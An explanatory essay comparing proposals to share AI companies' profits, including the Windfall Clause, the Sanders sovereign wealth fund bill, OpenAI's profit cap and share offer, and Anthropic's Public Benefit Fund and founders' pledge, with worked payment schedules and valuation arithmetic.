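# Sharing AI Profits: The Windfall Clause and Company Pledges versus Taxation, Public Funds and Public Ownership

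## Who receives AI profits and who controls AI companies: the background

If a few companies come to earn very large profits from artificial intelligence (AI), the money will go mainly to their shareholders unless somebody arranges otherwise. Researchers, politicians and some of the companies have proposed alternatives since the mid-2010s. In some proposals, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits or shares. In others, the state taxes the profits, takes shares for a public fund, or owns AI systems outright and directs their use. The proposals differ at least as much over who should run the companies as over who should get the income.

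Both disagreements surfaced in Washington in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares and put it in a public fund. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked to see Sanders the same week. According to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman said that he too wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. Sanders's staff insisted on 50% because they wanted the public to have decision-making power.

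A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed donating 5% of its shares to a public fund. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage. His model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. In early July neither OpenAI nor the White House had confirmed the terms. In June Roll Call (2026) had described the Sanders bill as unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress.

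### Income rights and control rights

A share in a company gives its holder income rights and control rights. Income rights are a claim on the profit that remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, which the holder receives as dividends or as a rise in the share price. Control rights are a say in what the company does, mainly a vote in the election of directors. In the simplest kind of company, the two come in equal proportion, so a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes.

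Lawyers can separate the right to a company's profits from the right to control it. A non-voting share gives its holder a claim on profits but no vote. A tax on profits works similarly. In years when a company has taxable profits, the 21% US federal corporate tax gives the Treasury roughly what a 21% non-voting holding would. A cash donation passes on income without transferring any votes. A "golden share", by contrast, lets a government veto certain decisions but entitles it to little or no profit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose estimate Lichtenberg cites, counts roughly 20 private companies in which the Trump administration holds stakes, some of them golden shares and some ordinary equity.

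The two leading AI start-ups have already separated income from control. A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI but legally controls the whole company, according to The Next Web. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the board. Carly Page of The Register concluded that Wall Street may fund Anthropic's ambitions but will not necessarily direct them (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*).

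Owning half the stock of a company with such a structure would not necessarily give the public half the votes, so the Sanders bill would have to replace existing arrangements as well as transfer shares. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the bill provides for voting rights, board representation and other governance rights along with the equity. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that the law would do two things, the first of which was to give the public a direct role in steering the technology. By contrast, a donation of 5% would not change who controls OpenAI, even if the shares came with votes.

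### Sorting the proposals

Most proposals can be classified by whether a company is free to refuse and whether the public gets only income or both income and control. The oldest detailed voluntary proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the University of Oxford.

| | Income only | Income plus control |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Windfall Clause: a company signs a contract to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. | Negotiated state investment: a government buys shares and bargains for a say in decisions. |
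| | Share donation: AI companies give a public fund a small percentage of their stock, without votes. | Share donation with votes: the same gift, with a shareholder's ordinary voice attached. |
| **Compulsory** | Profit tax: the state takes a percentage of profits each year. | Sanders bill: large AI companies hand over half their stock, with votes and board seats. |
| | Non-voting equity levy: companies must issue the public shares that carry no vote. | Full public ownership: a public body owns AI systems and directs what they do. |

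Some real cases are hard to place in the table. OpenAI's offer could fall in either column, because nobody has settled what voting rights the donated shares would carry. President Trump said in June that he wanted Americans to be partners in the AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that he was discussing voluntary stakes, but as of July the administration had published no details. Chinese state-backed venture funds are a clearer example of negotiated investment with control, since their stakes often bring decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service.

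A company's agreement can also be only partly voluntary. Axios reports that the US government has often acquired its recent holdings in exchange for federal money that was originally meant to come without ownership conditions. A company that donates 5% while a senator is proposing to take 50% is not choosing entirely freely.

### Why anyone expects an unusual surplus

Companies have made fortunes from new technology before without prompting plans to take half their stock. The case for treating AI differently rests on three uncertain expectations, all of which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss.

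The first is that capital will replace labour. A business divides its income between its workers and its owners, and if software does the work, more goes to the owners. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily employers swap human work for automated work as relative costs change. If σ is below 1, human and automated work complement each other, and wages rise as automation spreads. If σ is above 1, the share of income that goes to wages falls.

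In a textbook model, the ratio of machine income to human income is proportional to (M/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where M is the quantity of automated work, L is the quantity of human work, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose humans and machines each start with half of all income, and automated work then grows a hundredfold relative to human work. If σ = 2, the ratio rises to 10 and the human share falls to about 9%. If σ = 0.5, the ratio falls to 1/100 and the human share rises to 99%. Output grows so much that pay per worker rises in both cases, even though the human share of income falls in the first. The bleaker forecasts assume near-perfect substitution, where a worker can earn no more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job.

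Nobody knows the value of σ for future AI systems, and the labour market evidence is so far inconclusive. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread disruption attributable to AI. But Lichtenberg points out that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 20% from its 2024 peak.

The second expectation is that a few firms will dominate. An AI model costs a great deal to develop but relatively little to run for one more customer, which favours large producers. O’Keefe and colleagues add that what a system learns from one task may transfer to others, so a company already active in many fields has an advantage in the next one. They also say this expectation could be wrong if skills are hard to transfer between fields or new methods need less data, and that economists were far from agreement.

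The AI market in 2026 looks both concentrated and competitive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. OpenAI won back customers partly with "aggressive price cuts", according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). If AI companies keep undercutting one another, the gains go to their customers and there may be no large surplus to share.

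The third element is concentrated share ownership, without which the other two would matter less. If every household owned an equal share of the stock market, a shift of income from wages to profits would return to the same people as shareholders. Most households own far less than that. This is why some reformers want to tax profits, while others want to change who owns the shares.

Economists call this surplus economic rent, meaning profit above what was needed to attract the investment. Suppose investors would have put $100 billion into a company for an expected return of $12 billion a year, and the company then earns $40 billion a year. The extra $28 billion a year is rent, because the investment would have happened without it. Rent is attractive to share because, in principle, taking it should not discourage anyone from building the next system.

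Risk makes this rent harder to measure. If investors back ten such companies and nine fail, the survivor would have to earn $120 billion a year to give them the same return on the $1 trillion they invested. Its $40 billion would fall well short of that, although an observer who looked only at the survivor would count $28 billion as rent. Much of the later argument about taxes and investment depends on how much of AI companies' profit is rent and how much is compensation for risk.

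Windfall profits, by contrast, are defined only by their size. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term for a single firm's annual profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. That threshold is currently more than $1 trillion. They considered profits on this scale "unlikely, but not implausible".

### What the companies earn at present

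No AI company is near that level, and the leading start-ups have barely begun to make profits. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). In the second quarter it had lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, so its losses are growing in dollars but shrinking relative to revenue. The Straits Times reported that in November OpenAI was nevertheless raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had put off its stock market listing until 2027.

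Anthropic is closer to breaking even. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and its operating loss $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan reports that the company mainly blames the price of computing power bought at short notice, though the quarter's costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting entry for notes that convert into shares, a liability that grows as the shares gain value. Revenue comparisons need some care because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some partner sales.

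Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 3 December its market value was close to $2.2 trillion, based on figures in ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Another developer, Elon Musk's xAI, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia make large profits, but Google and Meta earn theirs mainly from advertising.

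Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at a little over thirty times each company's annualised third-quarter revenue because they expect profits that have yet to arrive. Anthropic has already committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen times its annualised revenue. The Congressional Research Service notes that canals, railways and the early internet all drew more investment than they could repay at the time, and that market corrections followed.

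A tax on profits or a Windfall Clause would collect next to nothing from OpenAI today, but its shares already have a price. At the November valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, up from $42.6 billion in the summer. That price rests on a forecast of future profits, and a public fund would lose money along with every other shareholder if the forecast proved wrong. Lichtenberg calls a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The criticism applies more to shares that a government buys than to shares that companies donate or surrender as a tax, for which the public pays nothing up front.

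### Where the ideas came from

The idea that citizens should live partly on the returns from publicly owned capital is much older than the AI industry. James Meade, a British economist who shared the Nobel prize in 1977, worked for decades on what he called a social dividend, an equal payment to every citizen financed partly from such returns. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he considered a heavily automated economy and feared that its income would go to a small number of owners while wages fell. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he wanted the state to own around half of the country's productive wealth and receive the income from it, but leave the running of companies to others. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because Britain's post-war governments had done the opposite. They had taken over the management of whole industries but gained little net income,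 because they compensated the former owners.

Concern about the effects of very advanced AI led the philosopher Nick Bostrom to suggest in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a company could adopt a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it would go to humanity as a whole. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues, who thank Bostrom for his help, worked out how a company might bind itself to such a promise.

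## The Windfall Clause: a contract to donate extreme profits

Bostrom's suggestion went undeveloped for several years, partly because colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, suspected that company law forbade it. Directors have a duty to manage a company on behalf of its shareholders, and promising to give away large profits looks like a breach of that duty. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern at the institute in 2018 and concluded that a company could legally make such a promise. He tells this story in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). By the time the full report came out, he worked at OpenAI, which had helped fund the report.

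The contract is between a signatory, the AI company that makes the promise, and a distributor, the body that receives the money. The distributor could be a grant-making fund or a trust for everyone alive. Because the promise is a contract, the distributor could sue for payment, but it might not win against such a powerful company.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign the Clause long before they were close to such profits. They expected bargaining to be calmer before anyone had become much richer than everyone else, and they thought people would be less likely to resist or disrupt the transition to advanced AI if they already had a claim on the gains. They also described the Clause as a kind of insurance for people against becoming unemployable. They did not offer it as a complete answer, and they were not very confident that companies should adopt it.

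O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall in two ways. In the short version of the paper, it means profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The full report uses a threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP). Profits can meet one definition but not the other. An oil company could pass 1% of GWP without any AI, while a firm with a transformative AI system might earn modest profits because rivals had copied it. The payment schedule depends only on the size of the profit, which is far easier to establish than its cause.

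### The schedule and its requirements

O'Keefe and colleagues call the schedule the windfall function, and they want it to have six properties. The first is transparency. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a company owes, because vague terms make disputes more likely and are harder to enforce. The second is scale-sensitivity, meaning that the obligation should depend on the size of the world economy. A profit of $1 trillion would be extraordinary today but less so in an economy ten times as large. Third, the payments should be large enough to address the problems that justify the Clause, such as mass unemployment.

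The fourth property is a pre-windfall commitment to make small payments well before profits become extreme. These payments would let the company and the distributor practise while little money was at stake, and would make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to bind itself. Incentive alignment requires that a company always keep more money when it earns more. It also requires that the company's total obligation never jump at a particular level of profit, since that would tempt the company to keep its profits just below that level. Competitiveness requires that a signatory still be able to invest enough to keep up with rivals that have not signed.

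Any schedule is a compromise between rates high enough to be adequate and rates low enough to keep signatories competitive. *The Windfall Clause* gives the following schedule as an illustration. The dollar figures assume a GWP of $117 trillion, roughly the International Monetary Fund's estimate for 2025.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes | Bracket in dollars |
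|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $117 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | Above $11.7 trillion |

Profit means income before income tax, including subsidiaries' profits. A designated body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for gross world product. The rates are marginal, as in an income tax, so each one applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The 1% rate is based on the approximate share of pre-tax profit that a typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, already gives to charity. The next rate is 20%, slightly below the American corporate tax rate of 21%.

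For a company whose profit is a share *p* of GWP, with *p* between 1% and 10%, the payment as a share of GWP is:

0.01 × (1% − 0.1%) + 0.20 × (*p* − 1%) = 0.009% + 0.20 × (*p* − 1%)

In the first of the report's two examples, a signatory earns profits equal to 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 0.009% of GWP on the next 0.9%, and 0.2% of GWP on the last 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of the company's profit.

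The second example is set in 2060, close to the year by which surveyed AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. A signatory makes a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. The company would keep about 90% of its pre-tax profit.

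The average rate rises slowly because so much of the profit falls in the lower brackets. A company that earned exactly 1% of GWP would donate 0.9% of its profit, and one that earned 10% of GWP would donate about 18%. The 50% rate would apply only to profit above 10% of GWP. To reach that level, a company with a 20% profit margin would need revenue equal to half of GWP.

### What today's companies would owe

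In 2018 GWP was about $85.8 trillion, so payments would have begun at a profit of $85.8 billion. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned more. Its profit of roughly $111 billion was 0.13% of GWP, and it would have owed about $250 million under the schedule. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion, or 0.07% of GWP. Both figures are profits after tax, but the Clause applies to profit before tax. Apple's pre-tax profit that year was about $73 billion, still below the threshold.

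Several technology companies' profits have since passed the first threshold. Alphabet (the parent of Google) reported earning about $159 billion before tax in 2025, Nvidia about $141 billion in the year to January 2026, Apple about $133 billion in the year to September 2025 and Microsoft about $124 billion in the year to June 2025. With that threshold at $117 billion, Alphabet would owe about $420 million, Nvidia $240 million, Apple $160 million and Microsoft $70 million. Together they would owe less than $1 billion on more than $550 billion of profit.

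Newer results would change these sums little, because each extra $10 billion of profit adds only $100 million to the bill. A company that earned $300 billion a year would owe about $1.8 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing. The companies that would pay today earn most of their money from advertising, phones, software and chips, and their payments would be about the size of an ordinary corporate giving programme. This is deliberate, because the 1% bracket is meant to establish the habit of paying. To reach the 20% rate, a company would need to earn seven times as much as Alphabet did in 2025.

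### Other ways to write the contract

Profit is a convenient measure for a contract, but companies can easily reduce it. Spending more on new buildings, equipment or research lowers reported profit in the years when those costs are recorded. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore thought a schedule based on market value, the total price of a company's shares, was especially promising. Managers have little reason to push their own share price down, and shareholders would object if they tried. In the podcast interview, O'Keefe said he increasingly thought this might be the right approach.

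A contract based on market value could also require payment from a company that had no profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but its market value in early December was nearly 2% of GWP. If the brackets applied to market value, Anthropic would already be in the third bracket. It would have to borrow or issue shares to pay, and its obligation would rise and fall with its share price.

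Paying in shares avoids the shortage of cash. The company would promise to issue a set number of new shares to a nonprofit distributor once its profits or market value passed a threshold. If it had 900 million shares and issued 100 million more, the distributor would receive a tenth of all future dividends, and every other holder's portion would fall by a tenth. Google made a similar promise with no threshold when it filed to go public in 2004. It said it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form, and it did so the following year.

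A company could write the trigger into a contingent convertible bond, a debt that turns into shares if a stated event occurs, in this case windfall profits. The distributor would hold the bond from the day of signing. The new shares would be non-voting, partly to avoid the legal duties that come with a change of control. The distributor would keep its shares even if profits later fell back, whereas under the cash schedule the company would owe nothing in such a year.

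Another variant limits what each investor can receive. OpenAI had such a structure when the report appeared. Its first investors could earn at most one hundred times what they had put in, and anything above that went to its nonprofit parent. Such a cap targets large individual fortunes more directly than a charge on the whole company does. It would also leave shareholders who had reached their limit unable to receive any more dividends.

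The paper also suggests that the terms could depend on a company's position when it signs, with a lower rate for one that is already likely to succeed, because the same promise costs it more. The contract could also take account of tax. The current schedule ignores the taxes a company pays, so a heavy new tax on AI profits would come on top of the donation. The paper tentatively recommends letting a well-designed global tax replace the obligation, but not a poorly designed national one, and would leave the decision to an independent panel.

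### Why a company might sign

Because the Windfall Clause is voluntary, companies need a reason to join. They must also believe that the commitments are credible. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) calls meeting both conditions a key challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost very little in expectation and bring benefits early.

Their estimate of the cost uses the 2060 example. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. Money due decades from now is worth less today, so they reduce each payment by 10% for every year of delay. The payments then have a present value of $64.9 billion, and a 1% chance of owing them costs $649 million. (The more usual method of discounting at 10% divides by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying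 by 0.9, and gives about $1.1 billion.)

For comparison, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million. The comparison makes the Clause look more expensive than it is, because Gilead's figure covers a single year and the $649 million covers all future years. But the $649 million estimate depends heavily on the 1% probability, which is an illustrative figure.

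In return, the company would gain goodwill from customers and an advantage in recruitment. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and employees at Google and Microsoft had recently protested against contracts with the military and the immigration authorities. The paper cites a 2013 study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A comparison between firms cannot show that a pledge would lower a particular company's wage bill, but the finding is consistent with some people accepting less pay to work for an employer they admire. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that whether companies signed would depend a great deal on employees' enthusiasm and managers' personal views.

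The other benefit is protection from governments. If one company earned trillions while many people lost their jobs, legislators would be under great pressure to tax it heavily or seize it. *The Windfall Clause* therefore suggests that the Clause might cost the company less than heavy taxation or seizure. Foreign governments would also have less reason to expropriate a company that had already promised their citizens a share.

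Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined the uranium for the first atomic bombs in the Belgian Congo, made a similar calculation. By 1946 its profits had become a political liability, and it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company was earning. Union Minière made its offer after it had earned the profits, while a signatory to the Clause would commit itself decades before earning them.

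This motive is in some tension with the Clause's purpose. *The Windfall Clause* says that the Clause is not meant to replace taxation and that governments would remain free to tax a signatory. But if signing makes heavy taxes less likely, some of the money the distributor receives would otherwise have gone to governments as tax. A footnote acknowledges that this could be bad for the public, because it settles the terms before anyone knows what the economy will look like. The net gain then depends on how much tax governments would have raised and whether the distributor would spend the money better than they would.

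The low cost of signing also weakens it as a signal. O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a costly signal, which would help the public tell companies that mean to share their gains from companies that only say so. But an insincere company can make a promise that costs almost nothing as easily as a sincere one can. O'Keefe joked about this in the interview by offering to promise 75% of any trillion dollars he received. The signal becomes convincing only when success is likely enough to give the promise a substantial expected cost, and by then fewer companies will want to sign.

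Signing could also make a company seem boastful for planning for trillions in profit, or remind politicians that it would be worth nationalising. "The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" replies that signing is, if anything, evidence that directors consider such profits unlikely, because otherwise they could hardly justify it to shareholders, but concedes that the public might not reason this way. The concern is much weaker now that investors value AI companies in the trillions and their executives talk openly about transforming the economy.

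### The closing window

"Every year that goes by, committing to this gets more expensive to firms," O'Keefe said in 2020. The cost rises because the profits become more likely and closer. If the company in the 2060 example had a 10% chance of success and only ten years to wait, the cost of signing, calculated the same way, would be about $170 billion instead of $649 million. Directors could defend the smaller figure as an investment in the company's reputation, but they would find the larger one very hard to defend, even if they personally wanted to sign.

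By late 2026 the leading AI companies are far closer to large profits than anyone was in 2020, but it may not be too late for them to sign this particular schedule. If investors pay twenty times annual earnings for a mature company, Anthropic's market value of $2.2 trillion corresponds to an eventual profit of about $110 billion a year after tax, which is close to the level at which the 1% rate begins. On this rough calculation, a signatory would owe very little if profits followed the expected path, and nearly all the cost of signing would come from the chance of profits many times larger. A stricter schedule would be much harder to sign now than in 2020.

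### Too mild, or never triggered

Some critics think the schedule's rates are far too low and would raise the top rate well above 50%. Bostrom's original version in effect set the top rate at 100%. With his ceiling of $1 trillion, a firm with a profit of $5 trillion would donate $4 trillion, about eight times as much as under the 2020 schedule.

O'Keefe and colleagues presented the numbers as a first attempt, and O'Keefe later said he would be very surprised if they proved right. They also had a reason to stop short of 100%. Under Bostrom's rule, once a company reached the ceiling, earning more would not benefit its shareholders, so it might as well stop trying or spend the excess on itself. A 50% rate always leaves shareholders something to gain. This is an argument against taking everything, but it does not show that 50% is better than 70% or 80%, and it does little to justify the even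 lower rates in the lower brackets.

Others doubt that any company will ever reach the 20% bracket. O'Keefe accepted that none might, because AI could disappoint, a government or university could build the decisive system, or the profits could be spread over so many companies that none earned a windfall.

The amount owed under the clause depends heavily on how profits are divided among companies. Suppose AI companies together earn 5% of GWP, or $5.85 trillion in a $117 trillion economy. If one company earns it all, it owes about $947 billion. If ten companies earn equal shares, each has a profit of 0.5% of GWP and pays only the 1% rate. Together they owe about $47 billion. The public would receive a twentieth as much from the same total profit, although people who had lost their jobs to AI might need the money just as badly.

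The authors reply that they designed the Clause for concentrated profits and that other policies should deal with other cases. If the windfall never comes, a signatory pays little or nothing, and society has lost only the effort of setting up the arrangement. They add that the promise could be useful even if nobody pays, because people who expect a share of the gains may fear AI less. That benefit depends on people knowing about the promise and believing it.

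No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. Companies may have preferred to make promises on their own terms, so the lack of signatories does not prove that the reasons for signing were bad. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund if stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). At Anthropic's market value in early December, that stake would be worth about $110 billion, while the 2020 schedule would currently collect nothing from the company. But the fund is an entity within Anthropic, whereas the Clause would give an outside distributor the right to sue. The commitment also does not rise in steps as profits grow.

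## What AI companies and their founders have pledged

OpenAI and Anthropic have made pledges on their own terms instead of signing a Windfall Clause. Some are already backed by shares, while others are statements of intent. OpenAI's offer of shares to the American public is still only being discussed. The table shows the terms as of early December 2026.

| Promise | Amount | Recipient | When it falls due | Who could sue |
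|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019 to 2025) | Everything above a fixed multiple of each investment, 100 times in the first round | OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Once investors had reached their caps | The nonprofit, or a state attorney general; OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's spending commitment | $25 billion | Health research and protection against AI risks | No date | No recipient, though attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity |
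| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company | A subsidiary that Anthropic owns | Anthropic has transferred the shares but set no date for grants | Probably nobody outside the company |
| Anthropic employee match | One or three company shares for each share an employee pledges | Charities and donor-advised funds | From spring 2027 for many employees | Possibly employees, under the plan's terms |
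| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of seven people's shares | Undecided | No date | Nobody |
| OpenAI's offer of shares | 1% to 5% of the company | A US public fund | No agreement yet | Nobody |

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in March 2019, when the nonprofit that ran it created a company to raise money from investors. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. The cap limited what each investor could receive over the life of the company and was not tied to annual profit or gross world product.

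Investors accepted the cap as a term of their investment, so the nonprofit had a legal claim to the excess. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could intervene if the nonprofit gave up that claim for too little money. But the parties could renegotiate the terms. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a 100-fold limit to 619-fold in ten years. Later investors wanted no cap. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion but reserved the right to halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

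In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. OpenAI removed the cap that October and gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on returns. In exchange the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The two attorneys general let the change go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions.

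Whether the nonprofit came out ahead depends on how much OpenAI ever pays its owners in total. Call this total *V*, and let *C* be the sum of all the old caps. Under the old terms the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. Under the new terms it receives 0.26*V*. The new terms give it more if *V* is below *C*/0.74, which is about 1.35 times the sum of the caps, and less if *V* is above that.

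Suppose the caps added up to $300 billion. If OpenAI pays out $350 billion, the nonprofit gets $91 billion under the new terms and would have got $50 billion under the old ones. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4.7 trillion. Under the new terms, the nonprofit therefore gets more in moderately good outcomes but loses most of the money in extreme ones, which Bostrom's clause was about.

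This comparison assumes that OpenAI would have grown just as large with the caps in place. If the caps had deterred investors, *V* would have been smaller and the old claim worth less. The Foundation also has a partial substitute for the lost claim, a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has called the extra stake significant but has not published its size.

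### The OpenAI Foundation's money

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, less any dilution from new share sales. The Foundation now gains financially as any other shareholder does, when the share price rises or OpenAI pays dividends. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon because it is losing $10 billion a quarter, so for now the Foundation can raise large sums mainly by selling shares.

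When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.3% of what its stake would be worth in November.

The OpenAI Foundation also wants to pay for help with the economic transition. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, it promises money to help governments and public institutions deliver their programmes. It also favours AI tools for people who cannot easily get advice on careers, law or personal finance. The Foundation makes these grants at its own discretion, so a worker who loses a job to AI has no claim on them.

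### Anthropic's fund and employee match

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in moving shares. It announced the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports, citing the company's securities filing, that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares. That was 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to acquire later. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November.

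Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is $83 a share, the price at which the shares first sold, so the first addition would become possible at about $124.50. This resembles the windfall schedule based on market value that O'Keefe came to prefer, except that the Clause would make contributions mandatory for signatories, while Anthropic's board can choose whether to add shares.

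How much the board could add depends on what "every 50%" means. If each step is half of the original baseline, a tenfold rise in the share price would allow 18 additions, or 36% of the company. If each step is 50% above the one before, the same rise would allow only five additions, or 10%. Canelakes reports that Anthropic will disclose more about the milestones and the fund's governance in the coming months. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start distributing money. Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, the fund has no independent owner who could take the company to court.

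About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a separate scheme, in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Together with the Public Benefit Fund, the total was about $156 billion. At the lower share price of 23 November, it was $144 billion, nearly a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

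Little of this money is available yet. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The donor cannot take the shares back, but no law requires the account to pay out anything in a given year.

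Anthropic's smaller commitments have clearer purposes. It has promised $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. These total $400 million, about half a per cent of the Public Benefit Fund's value in late November.

### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the pledge's value has risen with the share price. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which put the pledge at about $21 billion. By October they held about $99 billion in stock, so the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each founder has about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg,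 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the listing price of $83, the seven stakes came to about $139 billion and the pledge to about $112 billion, which would leave each founder with roughly $4 billion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted to the US regulator on 26 October, describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as quoted by Canelakes. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. American courts have sometimes enforced a promise to a charity that had already acted on it, but the founders have named no charity.

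The founders cannot give away much stock immediately because their shares are locked for up to 365 days from 18 November, though some may be released after about 180 days. The first real evidence of whether they will keep their promise should therefore come in 2027.

The Windfall Clause would reduce the income of every shareholder in the company, while the founders' philanthropic pledge draws only on their own shares, about a tenth of the company. The Public Benefit Fund is closer to the Clause because the new shares dilute every shareholder's stake.

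### The Public Wealth Fund

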